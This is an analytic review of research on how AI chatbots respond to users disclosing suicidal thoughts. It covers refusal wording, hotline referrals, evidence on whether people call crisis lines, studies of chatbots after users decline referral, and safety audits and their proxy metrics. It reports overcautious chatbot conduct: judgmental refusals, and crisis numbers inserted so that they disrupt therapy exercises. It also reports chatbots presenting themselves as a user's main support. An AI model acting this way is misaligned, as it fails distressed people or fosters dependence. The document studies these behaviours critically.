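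To study how models word refusals, Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and used a language model to label the features of each refusal. Refusals about suicide and self-harm contained more empathy than those in any other category. Even so, about 40% of them took what the researchers call a negative stance, presenting the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude, because people who think about harming themselves often already feel ashamed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models of early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but their models of early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. Li and colleagues did not test how the wording of a refusal affects the person reading it.

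Developers can fairly easily change how a model words its refusals. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 27B a long instruction, based on crisis-intervention methods, to decline warmly, offer a self-help step suited to the person, suggest professional resources and close on a hopeful note. On 500 risky prompts, the average quality score rose 28.1%, from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. A language model gave the scores using four criteria that largely matched the instruction, one of which simply checked for outside resources. The higher score therefore shows that the model followed the instruction, but not whether a distressed reader would feel or do any better.

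Barmina and colleagues also trained the model directly to refuse and refer people to resources. It then did so almost every time, but its replies became less relevant to what the person had written. A model trained to attach resources to every sensitive message will also attach them where they do harm.

### Interrupting a therapy exercise

Prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, is one setting where giving a crisis number can do harm. In its central exercise, the patient relives a traumatic memory and describes it as if it were happening now, while the therapist keeps them engaged with it and regularly asks how distressed they are. Patients learn from experience that they can bear the distress. Reassurance and distraction interfere with this learning because they help the patient avoid the memory.

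In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested how language models would act as the therapist. They had four models each reply to 250 moments from synthetic therapy conversations. Three other language models judged the replies, partly on whether they suited the treatment. In one scenario, a patient is reliving a car crash and describes being frozen in front of oncoming traffic. The reference answer only asks the patient to rate their distress. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite instead told the patient to notice their feet on the floor, assured them they were safe, and suggested emergency services or a crisis line if they could not keep themselves safe.

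The judges flagged 274 insertions of crisis resources like this one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139, Qwen 3.5 122B for 83, GPT-OSS-20B for 50 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 2. They flagged interrupting the memory with grounding even more often, 474 times across the first three models.

The clinical objection to giving a crisis number at this point is that it treats a memory as an emergency. This suggests to patients that their distress is dangerous, when the exercise is supposed to teach them the opposite, and it may weaken their trust in the treatment. The objection rests on the published treatment protocol and the researchers' own reasoning. One of the researchers, Andrew Sherrill, works in Emory University's psychiatry department, but no panel of clinicians scored the replies and no patients received them.

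The 274 flags probably come from a smaller number of replies. Suhas and colleagues drew them from 866 "cases" of inappropriate replies. These cases seem to be verdicts by individual judges, because the average scores imply that the three judges together rated replies inappropriate about 870 times. A reply that all three rated inappropriate would then count three times, so the 274 flags could come from as few as 93 replies.

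The judges also disagreed on how well the replies suited the treatment, with Claude Opus 4.6 giving an average of 0.52 out of 1 and GPT-5.4 giving 0.90. Suhas and colleagues explain that Opus recognized the therapy exercise, whereas GPT-5.4 judged the replies as part of an ordinary supportive conversation. A chatbot faces the same ambiguity with real users. Someone who writes in the present tense that they are hurt and alone may be doing an exercise or may need an ambulance. If the chatbot cannot tell which, mentioning emergency services is a reasonable precaution, even though it would spoil an exercise.

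The researchers ran a second test with cognitive restructuring, in which a therapist helps someone challenge an unhelpful thought and find a more balanced one. All four models did well on 146 ordinary exercises. The researchers then added a sentence about thoughts of self-harm to 29 mild exercises, such as a complaint about housework. GPT-OSS-20B began to leave exercises unfinished, and its completion score fell from 0.92 to 0.71. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually finished them, but the judges flagged safety language in 31% of their verdicts on its responses, up from 0.7%. Qwen and Gemini hardly changed.

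Suhas and colleagues conclude that the same failure appears in both therapies, but in their figures the models ranked differently in each. Of the models, Sonnet interfered least with exposure therapy and most with cognitive restructuring. It is also doubtful that Sonnet's additions made its responses worse. Sonnet typically acknowledged the thoughts of self-harm, did the exercise and then checked on the person's safety. A trained gatekeeper would ask about safety too. The judges counted this as interference because the instructions for the exercise allowed crisis resources only in imminent danger.

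### Withdrawing from people at risk

A chatbot can also turn someone away gradually. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients talking to an open-source model, OLMo-2-32b. In each message, the client disclosed one more risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, until they had disclosed all seven. The participants put the messages in their own words and scored each reply for the five parts of a safe reply that Saltz and Leibowicz list, from acknowledging the risk to inviting the person to keep talking.

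Nearly all of the 829 replies showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek help, but only 14% invited the client to keep talking. By the seventh message, the model was only 16% as likely to offer this invitation as after the first. It also became more likely to acknowledge the risk over those messages, so a failure to notice the danger does not explain the drop in invitations.

Judd and colleagues regard this withdrawal as a hazard because people may take it as a sign of stigma and stop seeking help. They also cite research finding that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not put the idea in someone's head and may make such thoughts less frequent. However, every message in their study added a risk factor, so the withdrawal might reflect the growing risk or just the growing length of the conversation. A comparison with equally long conversations about something harmless would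 have distinguished between these explanations. The study also covers only one model, and the therapists scored its replies without observing their effect on anyone in distress.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, compared eight models on about 3,200 social media posts that mention suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a reply as a refusal if it declined outright, gave a referral instead of engaging, or offered only generic text. Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the collection, Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7%. The other five models refused almost none. The refusals seem to occur partly because models handle these posts with the same internal mechanism they use to reject harmful requests of every kind, since suppressing it in two models nearly eliminated their outright refusals of people describing suicidal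 thoughts.

Fewer refusals did not make the replies safer. A language model checked each reply against a list of 29 problems, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-8B which suicide-related themes a Reddit post contained, its refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with at least one problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. The researchers also gave models a protocol, developed with clinicians, for acknowledging distress, checking on immediate safety and pointing to support. This significantly reduced the share of problem replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and collection, and reduced refusals in the models that refused most. When models received both the protocol and the themes, 1.9% to 3.3% of their replies to the Reddit posts had a problem.

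If one of these models would otherwise have given its default reply, the person might lose little from a refusal, because that reply could well be poor. But the refusal cost compares a refusal with the best reply the chatbot could have given, and the protocol shows that the same models can do much better without retraining. We don't know how much better a distressed person would fare with those replies, because the scores describe replies to single posts.

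### When refusing protects

The clearest case for refusing is a request for information that someone could use to harm themselves. Goel and colleagues accept firm limits here but argue that these need not stop a chatbot from responding to the distress around the request. A therapist interviewed by Tang and colleagues made a similar distinction about a user who had asked a chatbot where to find methamphetamine. She could see why the chatbot disengaged, but in a clinic she would have asked what the person hoped to get from it. The answer might be that a landlord had offered to waive the rent in exchange for the drug.

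The protection from refusing to give dangerous information is as hard to see as the benefit of a supportive conversation. If someone asks for such information at night, does not get it, and feels less desperate by morning, no record will connect the refusal with their survival. An estimate that counted only the harms of refusing would be biased too.

A second reason for caution is that users may come to rely on a chatbot too much. Professionals told Tang and colleagues that chatbots have no settled role, so a user may expect one product to be doctor, partner and financial adviser at once. Sophie Rottenberg's mother feared that a chatbot had taken the place of people who could have intervened. Refusing can limit reliance, but it protects the person only if they then turn to someone else. One woman whom Tang and colleagues interviewed has limited energy because of a disability, and she uses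 ChatGPT to save that energy for the people she can see. She said that without it she would not suddenly have a full social calendar and would just be "more alone and more sad".

A reply can also encourage contact with others without ending the conversation. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* records separately whether a reply presses the user to seek outside help and whether it presents the chatbot as the user's source of support. A reply does both if it tells the user another person would be a better choice but the chatbot will keep talking in the meantime.

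Most of the professionals whom Tang and colleagues interviewed supported referring people in crisis to human care, mainly because of unpredictability. One reasoned that nobody knows how a user will interpret what the AI says, so the safest course is to defer to a professional. They also knew that referrals have drawbacks, and the therapist who discussed the drug request said that a crisis number alone could make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them". Goel and colleagues' findings partly support the professionals, since models that engaged without guidance often replied badly. But written guidance made the replies much more consistent, which weakens the case for refusing as a general rule.

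In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion from the professionals. They grant that avoiding the subject protects users from unreliable guidance and prevents deliberate misuse. But they call this design "unacceptable" and argue that it mainly protects developers from liability and abandons people who have no one else. One of their examples is a teenager who mentions distress for the first time, gets a standard helpline message, and decides not to try again.

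They would have chatbots act like community helpers, or trained lay gatekeepers. Such a chatbot would ask directly about risk, keep talking with the person before and during a referral, and help them choose a manageable next step. It might let them rehearse a call to a crisis line, for example. The chatbot should also say that trained people are more reliable, avoid encouraging dependence, and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objects. Younger children would need stricter safeguards.

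The paper makes an argument but presents no new data. Its authors disclose interests in the outcome. Seven of the 14 worked for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, during at least part of the paper's preparation, and two others work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. The paper recommends legal protection for developers who follow agreed design guidelines, which could benefit Microsoft, and it uses the kind of helper that LivingWorks trains as its model. None of this makes the argument wrong, but the claim that engaging does more good than harm needs evidence from elsewhere.

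Both sides want people in crisis to reach human help, which they regard as more reliable than a chatbot. They disagree about what the chatbot should do for someone who cannot or will not take the referral. Ending the conversation with a crisis number does little harm if most people who receive the number use it and get help, but if most do not, it leaves them in much the same position as a bare refusal would.

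## What happens after a chatbot gives a hotline number

A crisis number helps someone only if several things go right in turn. The chatbot has to show the number, and the person has to notice it, judge that it applies to them and contact the line. Then a counselor has to answer, and the contact has to leave the person better off. If we measure each share among the people who got through the step before, the share who benefit is the product of all six:

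benefit = shown × noticed × judged relevant × contacted × answered × helped

The table follows 10,000 people who have told a chatbot that they are in crisis. All the percentages are assumed, for illustration.

| Step | Share who get through it (illustrative) | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot shows the number | 90% | 9,000 |
| The person notices it | 80% | 7,200 |
| The person judges it relevant | 50% | 3,600 |
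| The person contacts the line | 10% | 360 |
| A counselor answers | 90% | 324 |
| The contact helps | 75% | 243 |

If the developer fixed every missed case and showed the number to all 10,000 people, 270 would benefit, 27 more than before. If instead the share who contact the line rose from 10% to 12%, about 292 would benefit, 49 more than before. The second change helps more people because the rates at each step are multiplied together, and going from 10% to 12% raises the result by a fifth, while going from 90% to 100% raises it by only a ninth.

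This calculation overstates the effect of giving the hotline number, because some of the 243 would have called anyway. The other 9,757 people get nothing from the number, and a redirect offers them nothing else. A redirect could still help more than a supportive conversation if ending the exchange made people much more likely to call, but none of the experiments described below tested this.

### How many people in crisis contact a line

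Most people who go through a mental health crisis never contact a crisis line, as Anderson, Eisenberg and colleagues found in *Mental health crises and help-seeking among US adults in 2024-2025* (2025). In their nationally representative survey of 1,916 adults, 8.9% reported a crisis in the past year. Of these, 72.6% had sought help, and 17.5% of those who sought help had contacted 988, so about 13% of everyone who had a crisis contacted 988. This estimate is imprecise because only about 170 people reported a crisis, of whom roughly 20 had contacted 988. More than half of the people who sought help went to a health care provider, and about 40% turned to family or friends.

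An earlier survey, conducted in June 2023, less than a year after 988 launched, found even lower use. *Use, Potential Use, and Awareness of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Purtle, McSorley and colleagues, 2023) included 388 adults with serious psychological distress in the past month. Nearly half had heard of 988, but only 23 (6.0%) had ever used it for themselves. Just 7 of those 23 said they would be very likely to use it in a future crisis.

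*Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, 2025) reports from the line's own records that 988 received 16.3 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and December 2024, about 8 million of them in 2024. The records do not show how many people made these contacts. Assuming an average of 1.5 contacts per person, the researchers estimated that 1.6% of the population used the line in 2024. With two contacts per person, the figure would be 1.2%. These estimates roughly agree with the survey by Anderson and colleagues, which implies that about 1.1% of adults used the line.

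These surveys ask about months or years, during which people may see the number many times, so the share who call after a single chatbot message is probably lower. In *Measuring Whether Behavioral Health Crisis Systems Reach People in Need*, Anderson (2026) points out that the United States can report how many contacts reach 988 and how many it answers, but even a high answer rate leaves out people who never call. They may not know about the line, may fear the police or involuntary treatment, or may distrust what will happen next. Anderson proposes measuring "effective coverage", the share of all people in need who receive a service good enough to help them. The six-step product applies this idea to one referral.

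### Experiments on getting more people to call

This problem arose with search engines before chatbots. Google shows a hotline banner above the results of some searches about suicide, and *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) tested whether advertisements could reach people in addition to the banner. The first campaign ran in the United States for 16 days in 2019. Google displayed the advertisement 16,505 times, and people clicked on it 664 times (4.0%). It led to a page with a link to the national hotline, and 101 calls followed, equal to 15% of the clicks and 0.6% of the times the advertisement appeared.

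This study comes closest to following a referral from one step to the next, but it had no comparison group. Some callers might have used the banner or found the number themselves without the campaign. The researchers compared the campaign's click rates with those of commercial advertising, which shows that it got attention by advertisers' standards but doesn't measure how many calls it added. They also note that people tend to overlook anything on a page that looks like a banner, which is a problem for chatbots too because several developers display crisis resources as banners.

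The second campaign, in Australia in 2022, randomized only the page people reached after clicking. Half of the visitors got a general page with stories from people who had been suicidal, calming activities and links to services, and half got a version tailored to their age. Tailoring did not help; among people who had searched for terms such as "feeling so alone", 23.9% engaged with the general page and 20.3% with the tailored ones. Engaging could mean clicking a link to call a service or just staying on the site for more than two minutes. Onie and colleagues measured no health outcomes and did not know which visitors were suicidal.

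*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports a direct test of whether people contact crisis services after being referred to them. The trial ran on Koko, an app where people post about a stressful situation and other users reply. The app randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions. Software, backed by human moderators in doubtful cases, then identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested serious danger. Both versions showed these people a list of crisis services, but only one also asked how likely they were to use the services. Only 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not calling and could tap one to read a short response. For instance, people who feared a visit from the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

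Several hours later, the app asked people whether they had tried any of the services. Of the 652 who answered, 48.9% of those given the exercise said yes, compared with 39.8% of those who saw only the list. Most people did not answer, and if we count all of them as not having used a service, the shares fall to 20.5% and 16.1%. That difference amounts to one more user of a crisis service for every 23 people assigned to the exercise.

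This is a worthwhile gain for a few screens of text, but it is not clear what people meant when they said they had tried a service. Some of the 1,580 had told the app that it was wrong and they were not in crisis, yet 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up reported using a crisis service, about the same as everyone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some had been in crisis after all. People may also have counted opening a link as trying a service. Few people named a suicide hotline (5.2% with the exercise and 4.6% without), while more named a text line (18.5% and 14.4%). The trial also cannot separate the effect of the exercise from the effect of asking people how likely they were to call.

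The reasons people gave for not calling may matter more for chatbots than the size of the effect. Among those who were not very likely to use the services, the most common reasons were "I just want to chat" (53.1%), not wanting the police (42.5%), and thoughts that felt too intense (30.7%). The designers left out one frequent reason, the belief that one is not really in danger and can cope alone, because they could not tell whether the person was mistaken. If chatbot users resemble Koko's, a redirect ends the conversation that many people reluctant to call came for.

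Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, asked whether social media platforms could do better than automatically showing a hotline to young people who search for or post about suicide. They ran a randomized test of a single-session intervention, a short self-guided exercise, and were interested in its effects on hope as well as help-seeking. Coppersmith and colleagues, discussed next, write that a similar automated exercise also increased the reported use of crisis resources, apparently referring to this trial. Like the earlier Koko result, this one relies on self-reports. Robert Morris, Koko's co-founder, was an author of both trials.

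Koko had already offered exercises of this kind through the social network Tumblr. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, 2022) reports that searching for any of more than 1,300 terms brought up links to crisis lines and a message from Koko's bot, which could lead to a five-to-eight-minute course. People completed the courses 6,179 times in a year and felt less hopeless or less self-hating right afterward. The study had no comparison group, and only people who finished a course gave ratings. Still, the courses offered immediate help to people who would not call anyone.

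The barrier exercise did much worse in a later study by some of the same researchers, *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 74 adults who had thought about suicide in the past week and sent them six short surveys a day for two weeks. Anyone who rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10 received a version of the exercise, at most once a day. The researchers sent it 221 times to 36 people, who responded 192 times. In follow-up surveys an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service. The most common reasons they gave were that it would not help (46%) and that they had handled things on their own (42%).

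With so few people and a result of zero, the true share could still be several percent, but it is very unlikely to be the 40% or more that Koko's users reported. The participants differed from Koko's users in ways that could explain the gap. Many already knew the lines, and the 25 who had called one in the past rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. A short text can correct a false belief about the police, but it can do less for someone who has called before and found the call useless. Some participants also got the exercise when their intent was quite low, and they may have seen no reason to call. Coppersmith and colleagues found that hardly anyone used a crisis service after the exercise, but without a comparison group they cannot conclude that it had no effect.

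### Whether the contact helps

People who complete a call to a crisis line mostly say it helped. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers an average of 13 days after they called one of 12 US crisis centers in 2020 or 2021. Nearly all (97.7%) said the call had helped them at least a little, and 88.1% said it had to some extent stopped them from killing themselves. Even so, 40.8% had thought about suicide again since the call.

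These figures probably overstate how well the line serves everyone who tries it. Counselors invited callers to take part after completing the crisis intervention, and did not ask anyone who needed emergency services. People who hung up partway through or never got through could not enter the study. Of the 1,169 people counselors asked, 900 agreed, and the researchers selected 642 of them and completed interviews with 437. The study also had no comparison group, and a caller who says the call stopped a suicide can only guess what would have happened without it.

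The gap between these callers and the dissatisfied ones in the ResourceBot study is partly due to how the studies recruited people. Coppersmith and colleagues recruited people who had recently been suicidal, which leaves out anyone whose crisis ended for good after a call. Gould and colleagues recruited people who had just finished a conversation with a counselor. The true average for callers probably lies between the two studies' results.

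Chatbot users may also prefer writing to phoning. Participants in the ResourceBot study made 81 requests for services they could text and 19 for services they could call. Gould and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which about two-thirds of suicidal people who used the Lifeline's chat service found it helpful, and nearly half felt less suicidal by the end of the chat. Those figures come from automated surveys, in which people may be franker than with an interviewer, so the results do not prove that chat works less well than a call.

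Other evidence supports the same conclusion and has the same weakness. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of nine studies of telephone lines, reports that suicidal distress fell after calls in all nine, though the studies measured it differently. People tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have improved without the call. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, rates a study of 646 calls to the US line for veterans as having a high risk of bias. That study classed 84% of the calls as ending well, but a referral to a local provider was enough for a call to qualify. The later section on changes in access covers whether 988 has reduced deaths.

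The counselor's behavior during the call seems to matter. In the interviews by Gould and colleagues, callers who felt that the counselor had listened, worked on the problem with them and talked openly about suicide were more likely to say that the call had helped a lot, and less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since. Referral to mental health services was not clearly associated with any of the outcomes. People who feel better may remember their counselor more kindly, and counselors may refer the callers who are worst off, so neither finding establishes a cause. Still, the findings give some reason to doubt that the referral is what makes a conversation helpful.

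### When the person says no

Most people do not take up a referral, so the chatbot's next reply matters a great deal. In September 2026, Subigya Nepal and three colleagues tested how chatbots respond at that point, using scripted conversations, in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Each conversation opened with a message that expressed a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The scripted user then changed the subject to medieval history. The researchers ran 150 conversations on each of 17 chatbots from eight companies, 2,550 in all.

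In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot's first reply contained a referral, and nearly all of these named a specific service. California's law on companion chatbots requires a referral of this kind. Showing the number more often after an explicit disclosure would therefore add almost nothing. In the illustrative table, the first step would be close to 100%.

Chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the person refused it. Persistence, the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending help, averaged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight chatbots stopped after a single refusal at least half the time, while 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth. Stating an intent to act, rather than a wish to be dead, raised persistence by only 1.26 refusals, so persistence depended far more on the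 chatbot than on the severity of what the person had disclosed.

The researchers compared older and newer versions of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in all five. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. It was already close to zero in the two Claude pairs and fell only slightly in the Gemini pair. The table shows five of the 17 chatbots, including one OpenAI pair (GPT-5.6 Luna and its successor, GPT-6 Luna).

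| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals (% of conversations) | Asked about safety (% of replies to refusals) | Offered to keep talking (% of replies to refusals) | Referred again after the change of subject (% of conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0 | 97.0 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7 | 99.2 | 94.6 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 83.5 | 97.3 | 1.3 |
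| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 76.0 |

Persistence alone is a poor guide to how a chatbot treats the person. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral almost every time but hardly ever asked whether the person was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral at once, asked about safety in every reply to a refusal, and returned to the referral in three-quarters of conversations after the subject had changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about as low on persistence but almost never returned to the referral. Persistence scores don't distinguish Claude from DeepSeek because the scripted refusals ended after the first reply without a referral.

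Chatbots that gave up sooner also presented themselves more often as the person's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). Claude Opus 5, for example, answered a first refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", although it also asked about safety in the same reply. Sophie Rottenberg's mother feared that ChatGPT had taken on this role for her daughter. Only the persistent chatbots received the later refusals, including one in which the person said the chatbot was the only one they could talk to, so the comparison is not quite even. But the pattern held when the researchers looked only at replies to the first refusal.

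The chatbots almost never asked why the person was refusing outside help. Of 8,818 replies that urged such help, 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. Gatekeeper training teaches people to ask this question, and the Koko exercise began with it.

The script made such questions harder to follow up because its user never softened or gave reasons beyond the fixed lines. The researchers tested the models without the instructions and banners that companies add in their consumer apps, so real users may see more referrals than the transcripts contain. Language models scored the replies, and in a check of 100 replies they agreed with a human rater on 90.9% of judgments.

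The study describes what chatbots do and states that the right amount of persistence is unknown. Repeating a referral may help because people in crisis are often ambivalent, and someone who refuses at first may agree an hour later. But repeating the same number doesn't address a fear of the police or a bad experience with an earlier call, and it may drive the person away. Dropping the subject keeps the person talking, but they may never reach anyone else.

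Whether a chatbot should repeat the hotline number depends on how many more people would contact the line, how many more would leave the chat, and how much each outcome matters to them. Nobody has measured these for chatbots. Suppose that repeating the number leads one more person in 100 to contact a crisis line and five more in 100 to close the chat. Repeating it then does more good only if contacting the line is worth over five times as much to a person as the rest of the conversation. That could easily be true if the chatbot's replies are poor or harmful, and false if it responds attentively and keeps checking on the person's safety.

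A chatbot can also ask what makes calling difficult, respond to the answer, and mention the number again when there is a new reason to. A randomized trial supports this approach, but it took place on a peer-support app in 2017, relied on users' own reports of what they did, and did not follow them long enough to learn whether they were better off.

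## Audits and expert ratings as stand-ins for real outcomes

It takes months to learn how people fare after a conversation with a chatbot, and few researchers have tried. Most instead score the chatbot's replies, which is only a proxy for how people fare.

A proxy can mislead even when it is correlated with the real outcome. To choose between two policies by their scores, we need to know that switching from one to the other moves the score and the real outcome in the same direction. For example, heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo, and randomized only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the beats. In the results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died over an average follow-up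 of about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs improved the proxy but increased deaths, probably by provoking dangerous heart rhythms.

A chatbot score could fail in the same way. Suppose people who receive a crisis number do better on average than people who don't, perhaps because those who say plainly what is wrong are also readier to accept help. If the score measures only whether the chatbot gives the number, a developer would raise it by making the chatbot give everyone the number and end the conversation. The score would not reflect any harm caused by ending those conversations.

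### How VERA-MH scores a chatbot

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, *VERA-MH*, 2026). Most of the team that built it works for Spring Health, a mental health company.

The first step is to simulate users. The team wrote 100 personas, with 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The personas also differ in age, isolation, past suicidal thoughts and willingness to disclose. A language model plays each persona in two conversations with the chatbot, each up to 30 turns long. In early versions, the simulated users wrote polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the team told the model to write more like the persona and to leave once the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many simulated users then left in apparent frustration.

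Clinicians helped to write the rubric, which covers whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it with a direct question, guides the person to human care, converses supportively and respects the limits of an AI. The chatbot's rating on each of these five dimensions can be "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" or "high potential for harm". A fourth rating, "not relevant", applies when the person shows no sign of risk.

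A second language model then judges the finished conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with those about the worst failures. The first failure it finds on a dimension determines the rating, so a chatbot is rated "best practice" only if it passes every question. The result is the share of conversations with each rating on each dimension.

Belli and colleagues chose to test safety rather than efficacy, citing the principle "first, do no harm". A chatbot could therefore get the highest scores without making anyone feel better. None of the five dimensions directly measures how many users leave in frustration, although a real person who closes the chat may have nowhere else to go.

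### What other audits found

Audits published within months of each other give very different impressions of how safe chatbots are. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), the most favorable, tested 125 configurations of 33 models on 200 simulated people, whose problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100. The average for clinical judgment, which includes recognizing the risk, was 99.8. Chatbots differed much more on risk exploration, which covers whether they asked about things like immediate danger, past attempts and sources of support. The average was 79.9 and the lowest score was 22.1.

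*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions that vary the teenager's behavior, such as whether they accept or decline an offer of help. Across 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, the failure rate on 22 safety criteria was 43.3%. It fell to 24.9% when a system prompt told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that it should put safety first. The prompt cut failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but even with it, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases.

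These rates make failure look more common than it is in a typical conversation, because Mock and colleagues counted a whole scenario as a failure on a criterion if the chatbot failed that criterion in any version of the scenario. When they compared individual versions without the prompt, chatbots failed 19.9% of the time if the teenager accepted help and 23.7% if the teenager declined.

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article from October 2026, reported new research showing that chatbots spot distress but "frequently fail to refer users to resources". The research appears to be *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, each with its own list of weighted criteria. The best of 25 models met 88.4% of the weighted criteria,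 and the median model met 71.4%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinician wanted it to take to connect the person with help.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help. More than three-quarters named a crisis line or emergency service. If the sample is typical, only about 2% of the recognized crises (5.5% of 35.3%) ended without any such route, although TIME's wording suggests that chatbots often leave people without any referral. Nepal and colleagues similarly found that almost every first reply to an explicit disclosure contains a referral.

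Longer replies also scored higher on DistressBench. The top model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 across all models, and adjusting for length moved that model from first place to seventh. Some of the extra words may be useful, such as the steps of a safety plan, but a person in crisis may not read the whole reply as the language model judge does.

The fourth audit, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026), was designed to provoke failures. A language model played people with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as winning agreement with a distorted belief. Running each combination three times with each of nine chatbots produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The chatbots behaved worst with users prone to psychosis or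 mania, and their replies grew more concerning as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 1.02 on a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10. Claude models had also played the user and the judge, but when GPT-5 played both roles instead, the average was still only 1.9. Because the simulated users were trying to provoke bad replies, the scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

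Weilnhammer and colleagues also came closest to testing a change of policy. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in a copy without the change, and the difference lasted for the five turns they followed. Whether a safer reply would also help a real person is unknown, because language models wrote both sides of the conversation.

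### What agreement between raters shows

Researchers usually defend their scores by showing that clinicians agree with one another and with the language model judge. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

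The judge can therefore stand in for these six clinicians, but they may not represent the profession, because they all worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), by Jafari, Rust and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies, and their agreement was only 0.087 to 0.295. That study used a different statistic, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for this to explain much of it. Jafari and colleagues concluded that the psychiatrists had different principles for judging replies, which better training in the rubric would not resolve.

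The form of the questions probably explains a good part of the difference. Two clinicians can easily agree that a chatbot asked a user directly about suicide but disagree about whether it should have. Belli and colleagues report that breaking their rubric into narrow questions made ratings more consistent. But such questions also hide disagreements about what the chatbot should do.

The other audits show similar limits. In K-Bench, the judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, without correcting for chance agreement. Vowels and colleagues calculated this figure on the transcripts they had used to calibrate the judge, so it may be lower on new ones. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. For SAFE-Teen, the judge matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of 612 decisions, but most of these were about whether a criterion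 applied at all. Chance-corrected agreement on the quality of the reply was 0.66, based on only 58 decisions.

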